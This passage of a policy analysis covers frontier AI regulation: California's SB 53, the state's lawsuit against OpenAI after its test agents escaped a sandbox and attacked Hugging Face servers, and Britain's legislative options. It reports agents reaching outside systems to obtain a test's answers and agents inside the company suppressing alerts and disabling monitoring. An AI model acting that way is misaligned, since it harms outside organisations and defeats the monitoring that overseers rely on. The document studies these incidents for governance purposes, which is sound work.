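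The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it was treating as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued the framework required safeguards against the model pursuing aims OpenAI didn't intend, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

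SB 53 made this a dispute about whether OpenAI had broken the law, when before 2026 it would only have been about whether the company had kept its word. But OpenAI had written the sentence in question, and its defence relied on that sentence's ambiguity.

It is hard to know how well developers have obeyed the confidential parts of the law. Cal OES's first anonymised report on incidents and the attorney general's first report on whistleblowers are not due until 2027. A developer may have told Cal OES about a serious problem and fixed it without the public knowing. The published record therefore probably understates what the law has done, though there is no way yet to tell by how much.

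### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to have no connection to the open internet. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, after its AI escaped that environment and gained access to Hugging Face's servers.

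Hugging Face investigated and concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on any other models, data or applications that its customers use. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or services.

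The state's account of the attack is more alarming. The attorney general's complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and that roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

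The complaint criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from the models it was testing, but this criticism is weaker than it sounds because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models this way. The stronger criticism concerns containment and monitoring. A company that tests the hacking skills of a model that won't refuse needs to be very sure that the model can't escape, and to notice quickly if it does.

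### Why SB 53 missed it

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the table compares each with what is publicly known about the incident.

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face incident |
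|---|---|
| Tampering with model weights, or unauthorised access to them, that leads to death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident | Known damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
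| A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but someone would have to establish both deception and a materially higher risk |

Only the last category leaves much room for argument. OpenAI's test was for hacking, and it wasn't obviously designed to make models deceive their developer. Hundreds of agents attacking another company together might also be good evidence that the risk of a catastrophe had risen. But the state concluded that the threshold wasn't met, and a company facing the same question would have little reason to interpret it more broadly.

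It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that a company is still testing, whereas California's SB 53 clearly covers development and internal use. The Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53 because it did not cause enough harm under the law's definition, which is built around deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses. That definition excludes most near misses, even though these are what a government would most like to hear about before a catastrophe.

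There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because a small office that receives thousands of trivial reports could overlook the serious one. Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices in implementing the law. There is some evidence that incidents could be this numerous. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a private lawsuit, cites news reports that developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of events in which models acted without human control.

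Legislators could limit the number of incident reports without making a death the condition for reporting. For example, they could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. This rule would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents, but not an agent that only accessed the wrong folder on its developer's own servers.

The vetoed SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and developers had 72 hours to report them. According to Pho, Wiener now says that Newsom should have chosen the original bill. He is probably right about reporting, but it is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, since the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI learned of the incident,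 and it didn't know until the victim called.

SB 53's procedure for keeping the law up to date doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

A month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had previously opposed the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026), but now said it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). For example, the amended law might require developers to monitor frontier models for serious security incidents during training and evaluation, and it might strengthen cybersecurity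 protections throughout a model's development, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案*, 2026).

Both proposals address what went wrong in July, but neither would by itself change the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer could therefore have a duty to watch for an attack like the one on Hugging Face but no duty to report it to the state.

OpenAI's change of position is good evidence that the incident altered what it was willing to support publicly, but weaker evidence that it changed its mind about regulation. OpenAI had to improve its monitoring anyway, and a law would make its competitors bear a similar cost. It also described its aim as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible safety laws that can later form the basis of a national standard. A company that operates in every state would prefer that to fifty different laws,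 though neither motive makes the proposals bad.

The request came about nine days before the Legislature's 2026 deadline for passing bills, leaving very little time for an amendment. In November, Singer and colleagues were still urging California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests the gap remained.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 took a different approach to the missing verification. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models or their developers against safety standards. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. This would give companies a reason to submit to outside checks, and the state would not have to employ the checkers.

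A developer would choose and pay its certifier, as banks once chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. A lenient certifier might therefore win more customers than a strict one. The defence would also weaken the threat of a lawsuit, which became California's main response to the Hugging Face attack.

### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to investigate OpenAI. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office described a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and wider monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California law.

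| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on how its models bypassed their controls |
| September | Bonta announces a formal investigation |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training its most capable models |
| 30 September | Bonta serves an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information |
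| 1 October | OpenAI's pause ends |
| 12 November | Four campaign groups prepare a lawsuit against OpenAI and four other developers |
| 16 November | Bonta sues OpenAI |

The dates of the pause come from Headwaters Wire's report on the complaint. A pause in training is a change at the deepest level of effect, and no law required this one. It began during Bonta's investigation, but also two days after newspapers reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal, so the investigation was at most part of the cause. It lasted six days, which may be long enough to fix a specific fault but not to rethink how a company tests its models.

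Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that apply to every kind of business. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, such as pollution of a river.

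The deception claim concerns OpenAI's safety promises. Bonta alleges that the company assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, while it was breaking its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that it failed to do the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If a court agrees, it will mean that even voluntary commitments already had some legal force, because a company can be liable for misleading people about the precautions it advertises.

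The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. Bonta argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer now has to guard against the company's experiments. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office objects to the public bearing that burden. OpenAI could answer that its agents attacked particular organisations and didn't interfere with a right that everyone shares. The state would presumably reply that nobody could tell in advance whom the agents would attack.

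The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The complaint does not establish that the others were comparable to the Hugging Face incident. Some may have been brief and harmless, and a company may have good reasons for not publishing details of a security flaw. But the larger number had not appeared in SB 53's public documents or OpenAI's own reports, and it emerged because an official with the power to demand answers questioned the company.

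Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A lawsuit gives him stronger tools than subpoenas because a judge can order a company to hand over documents and punish it if it refuses.

The suit seeks:

- court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the alleged nuisance
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group
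- repayment of money or property obtained improperly
- surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate was only $1,250 a violation, but the total was high because the company had made so many misleading statements. A court that counted each misleading message about OpenAI's safety separately could also impose a large total.

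The court orders could matter more than the money. SB 53 provides for fines when a developer breaks its framework, but has no provision for a court to order changes to how the developer tests models. That may help explain why Bonta used the older laws, although the alleged failure to follow the Preparedness Framework also looks like it might be punishable under SB 53. Legislators had kept the older laws available by stating that the act's duties are in addition to those under other laws. If they had made SB 53 the only law governing frontier developers' safety, the state might have had no case.

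OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

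The first point is partly fair. The campaign groups' suit uses the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police, which press accounts attribute to an Anthropic model. The fact that other developers have the same problem is a good argument for a law that binds them all, but a weak defence for the company whose agents carried out the best-documented attack.

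General law has let California act where its AI law could not, but it mostly operates after something has gone wrong, and it can be very slow. Californian local governments began a public nuisance case over lead paint in 2000 and reached a $305 million settlement with the manufacturers in 2019. A judge can act sooner by granting a temporary order, but would have to make technical decisions about AI testing without the expertise of a body like Britain's institute. Other developers also can't be sure what the law requires until a court decides.

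The suit could also make companies less open. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The public would want developers to publish such facts. A competitor that saw OpenAI's disclosures used as evidence against it might disclose less. A wider duty to report incidents would reduce that temptation, because staying silent would also carry legal risk.

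## Which governments can bind frontier developers, with or without a law

California can sue OpenAI easily because the company is based there. Most other frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a middle power that copied California's statute would be trying to regulate companies whose staff and computers are mostly abroad. Those companies might ignore the law or keep their newest models out of the country.

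### Reynolds's case against a British law

Jonathan Reynolds made this argument on BBC television on 6 December 2026. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports his premise that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, which limits what a British law could achieve. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his main fear, that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds said that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear.

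Losing access to the newest models would harm Britain's safety as well as its economy. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. If attackers had the newest models and British officials didn't, the country could be less safe than before it legislated.

Reynolds's warning covers both the public's access to released products and the AI Security Institute's (AISI) early access. Officials fear a new regulator could jeopardise that early access, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Developers lose almost nothing by withdrawing it, so this is the more realistic fear. But AISI lost its early access for a month in autumn 2026, when Britain had no frontier AI law, so avoiding legislation doesn't guarantee early access.

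Smith cites research by GovAI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI statute that could explain its 7%. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between the two figures, which is unlikely given Europe's other digital laws, it would account for one release in 25. One missing model could still matter a great deal if it was the best at finding software flaws.

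The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament has the legal power to do so, but whether developers would accept the terms depends on what Britain could withhold from them.

### What gives a state leverage

The size of a country's market limits how much a developer will give up to stay in it. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion earns 4% of it, or $2 billion, in Britain. A law that delayed each new model by four weeks in Britain alone would cost the developer at most about $154 million per release, and probably far less, since customers could keep using the previous model. It would have little reason to leave. If the law instead delayed each release worldwide, at the $500 million per delay assumed earlier, four releases a year would cost the developer $2 billion, as much as it earns in Britain. These figures are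 illustrative, but they suggest that a middle power can regulate what a company sells locally much more easily than what it does worldwide.

Companies sometimes carry out threats to withdraw. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Google kept carrying news and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, because news mattered more to its search engine than to Meta's social networks.

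Offices and staff give courts someone to summon and assets to seize. Britain has more of this leverage than most middle powers, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. But a company can close an office, as X did in Brazil in August 2024 after a judge threatened its legal representative with arrest. The Supreme Court then blocked the whole service. To regain access to Brazilian users, X paid fines, removed accounts and appointed a new representative, and it returned in October.

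A government could inspect the data centres in its country where developers train models, or restrict their power supply, but Britain hosts little frontier training. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in autumn 2026 that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated English law, under which rights holders usually have to sue. Getty Images sued Stability AI, alleging that the developer had copied its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that claim when it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. A British safety law that applied only to training in Britain would likewise not cover models trained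 abroad.

Governments are also customers, but withdrawing their business may not change a developer's policy, even when the customer is the largest government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept the restrictions and went to court. A British ministry would have less leverage because its contracts would be worth much less.

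Export controls could be more powerful, since training depends on a few suppliers of specialised equipment. The United States controls sales of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. No middle power has used export controls to demand safety tests from American developers. Doing so would hurt its own exporters and invite retaliation from Washington, so this leverage is mostly theoretical.

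### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy was the best early test of whether a country without a frontier developer can impose conditions on one. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The regulator objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, produced false statements about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

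On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do, mostly by the end of the month, to get the order lifted.

| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Tell users and non-users how it processes their data | Published a fuller privacy notice and showed it before sign-up |
| Base training on consent or "legitimate interest", instead of on its contract with users | Relied on legitimate interest |
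| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Gave people in Europe an opt-out form |
| Let people correct or erase false information about themselves | Offered erasure, and said correction was technically impossible for the time being |
| Ask users' ages immediately, and add a stronger age check by 30 September | Made users confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent |

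ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline there. Italy had no AI statute at the time, and OpenAI had no office in the country. The Garante needed only a binding data protection law, the power to impose large fines, and a company that wanted to sell its product in Italy.

Italian revenue was probably a small part of OpenAI's motive. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed and said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period, which implies it earned less than €1 million there. OpenAI probably cared more that other European regulators could apply the same law. Two weeks after the suspension, the regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. Italy therefore had some of the EU's leverage, which Britain gave up when it left the EU.

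The demands were also easy to meet. OpenAI could add forms and notices in weeks without retraining a model, and the Garante accepted erasure instead when OpenAI said it couldn't correct errors. None of the demands concerned dangerous capabilities. The case shows that a regulator can stop a service quickly and obtain specific changes to it, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would have delayed a new model worldwide at Italy's request.

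The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days after the suspension, then recovered. Use of tools to get around internet blocks rose at the same time. A block may therefore put pressure on a company through lost sales and publicity but do little to keep determined users away from a dangerous model.

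The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. In January 2025 DeepSeek told the regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the open weights. Regulators have less leverage over a developer that gives its models away, because it has fewer sales to lose.

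### How Washington controlled releases without a statute

The US government can influence decisions that Italy could not. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its GPT-5.6 model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration had also taken control of who received some of the most capable new models. Anthropic had been offering its Mythos cybersecurity model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar scheme called Daybreak. Both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation "voluntary", but people familiar with the arrangement disputed this in comments to CNBC.

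This affected release itself, which is the deepest level of effect, and no frontier AI statute required it. But it was not a success for non-statutory principles, because those tell every developer in advance what standard to meet, and here officials decided case by case which organisations could have a model. The companies also had strong reasons to stay on good terms with their home government, and a published principle alone would not have given them those reasons.

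Anthropic had chosen to limit access to Mythos before the government took over the list, so the administration changed who received the model more than whether Anthropic restricted it. The request about GPT-5.6 is better evidence that the government changed how widely a company released a model.

Informal control lets a government respond to a new capability within days, but it has serious drawbacks. Officials don't have to publish their reasons, a rejected partner has no clear way to appeal, and the policy can change within weeks, as it did over AISI's access in the autumn. Approving a list of customers also doesn't make a model safer for those who receive it.

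China, the other main home of frontier developers, combines informal pressure with binding rules. Since August 2023 it has required many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with regulators, although much of that scrutiny concerns political content. A middle power can't gain the same influence as either government by publishing better principles or copying its laws, because much of that influence comes from having the developers based in the country.

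### Britain's legislative plans

Britain has repeatedly moved toward legislation and then backed away. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By September it was drafting a bill that, according to the Tony Blair Institute, was meant to make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government never introduced that bill.

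Pressure grew again after AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. eWeek reported that ministers were considering a statutory duty to test models before deployment.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 September | Ministers are reported to be exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security |
| 7 September | Peers are reported to want emergency powers, including an AI "kill switch" |
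| 8 October | Narayan is reported to have refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" |
| 12 October | Narayan promises to "legislate wherever necessary" and says ministers may strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| 19 October | The government tables a new clause on AI for that bill |
| 6 December | Reynolds rejects a legal duty to test models before release |

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported the September plan to restrict access. The peers' idea appears in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026), whose headline adds that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. The two problems are connected because a minister would hesitate to shut down a dangerous foreign model if hospitals and banks depended on it.

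By 6 December, compulsory testing before release was no longer government policy, though it still had support among officials. Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for such testing to become the norm. Testing could become the norm without a law, so Metreweli and Reynolds could both have been expressing government policy, but only a law would give AISI the right to insist on testing.

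The October clause is less direct. The existing regulations protect essential services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water, as a minister explained in a July debate published by Westminster Brief. Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government would then have broad discretion to inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its own models and impose sanctions if it refused.

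Ministers have described a narrower purpose. In an October statement, Narayan mentioned identifying near misses, reducing risks that spread between organisations and learning from incidents. Both accounts may be accurate, since governments often take wide powers for a limited initial use. If Smith's reading is right, the government asked in October for a power to require testing, and in December Reynolds argued against using it. These positions are easier to reconcile if ministers mean to use the power only for models that essential services already rely on.

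This route gives the government leverage over developers that sell to British hospitals and power companies, because they would lose those customers by refusing to cooperate. But a supplier normally comes under the bill because an essential service depends on its product, so the government may gain power over a developer only after its model is released. Even a very dangerous model could fall outside the bill if no essential service uses it.

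The clause did not yet constrain any developer in early December. The government had tabled it for the bill's last main amending stage in the House of Lords, with debate expected on 26 October, and the clause depends on secondary legislation and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper. Smith's complaint that Parliament had little time to examine such a broad power is reasonable, especially since the details that matter most to developers will come later, in regulations that Parliament usually can't amend.

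### Three options for a middle power

#### Acting with others

Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. The combined economies of Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia are about two-thirds the size of the EU's. A developer that could leave one of these five markets would find it much harder to leave them all, and a shared testing requirement would let it satisfy all five governments with one set of results.

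Regulators in different countries have had some success when they pressed a company at the same time. Meta paused its use of public posts for training in 2024 after British and Irish authorities objected, and X introduced measures against Grok's sexualised images while several countries were investigating it. In both cases the regulators already had binding laws and didn't need a treaty. When governments have acted together on frontier risk itself, as at Seoul, they have so far obtained voluntary promises.

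Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to begin work on a "new global code" for AI, Breese reports. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement could cover nearly every frontier developer. But it works by consensus, so either country could insist on weak wording. A smaller group of middle powers could agree on more demanding terms, but it would have less power to enforce them on companies abroad. The group would also need a way to check compliance. Narayan has said Britain will explore whether its expertise in computer hardware could help to verify developers' claims, but has not yet announced any details.

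#### Aligning with the EU or California

A middle power could require developers to send it the documents they already prepare for other regulators. Britain might ask for the safety report that a company gives the EU's AI Office, or for a copy of any incident report it files in California. This would add almost no cost, which would remove most of the reason to withhold a model. The Tony Blair Institute recommended in 2024 that Britain stay consistent with American and European rules as far as geopolitics allowed.

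New York and Illinois copied California's design without driving developers away, but all three states are in the companies' home country. The EU is better evidence of what a foreign government can do. Most leading American developers signed its Code of Practice, and Anthropic agreed to give the European Commission access to Mythos before the Commission had the power to require it. Britain's smaller market would give it less leverage, but it would also be asking for much less.

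If Britain copied other governments' duties, it would also copy their defects. A British version of California's incident rule, for example, would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. A British duty to hand over Californian reports would also depend on California's law staying in force, and might produce nothing if Congress overrode the state laws. Parliament could avoid this dependence by writing the duty into British law in full and accepting an EU or Californian report as one way to meet it.

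Reynolds's objection is weak against this option. He was arguing against compulsory testing before release, which requires a company to hand over its most valuable unreleased product. A duty to send an existing report, or to tell the British government when an AI agent breaks into a British computer system, gives a developer very little reason to leave.

#### Making market access conditional

Italy and Brazil both got results by blocking a service until the company met specific conditions. Indonesia and Malaysia also blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexualised images, and restored it within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. X was under pressure from larger markets at the time, so the promise can't be credited to these two blocks alone. The cases still show that a middle power's regulator can act against a foreign AI product without waiting for the US or the EU.

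All of these governments demanded changes to a product already on sale. A rule requiring AISI to test frontier models before they enter the British market would be harder to impose. A developer could offer its model elsewhere first, leaving British companies and cyber defenders with an older one. The White House might also have instructed the developer not to share the new model at all. Parliament could reduce the risk by setting a short deadline for the tests, allowing the model onto the market if AISI missed the deadline, and exempting access for people who defend essential services.

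Conditional access also works better against some dangers than others. It could make a chatbot safer for British teenagers, but it would do little about criminals abroad and nothing about a model that escaped during an internal test in San Francisco. To address those dangers, a middle power needs influence over what developers do before they sell anything. That influence depends much more on the governments of the countries where developers train their models.
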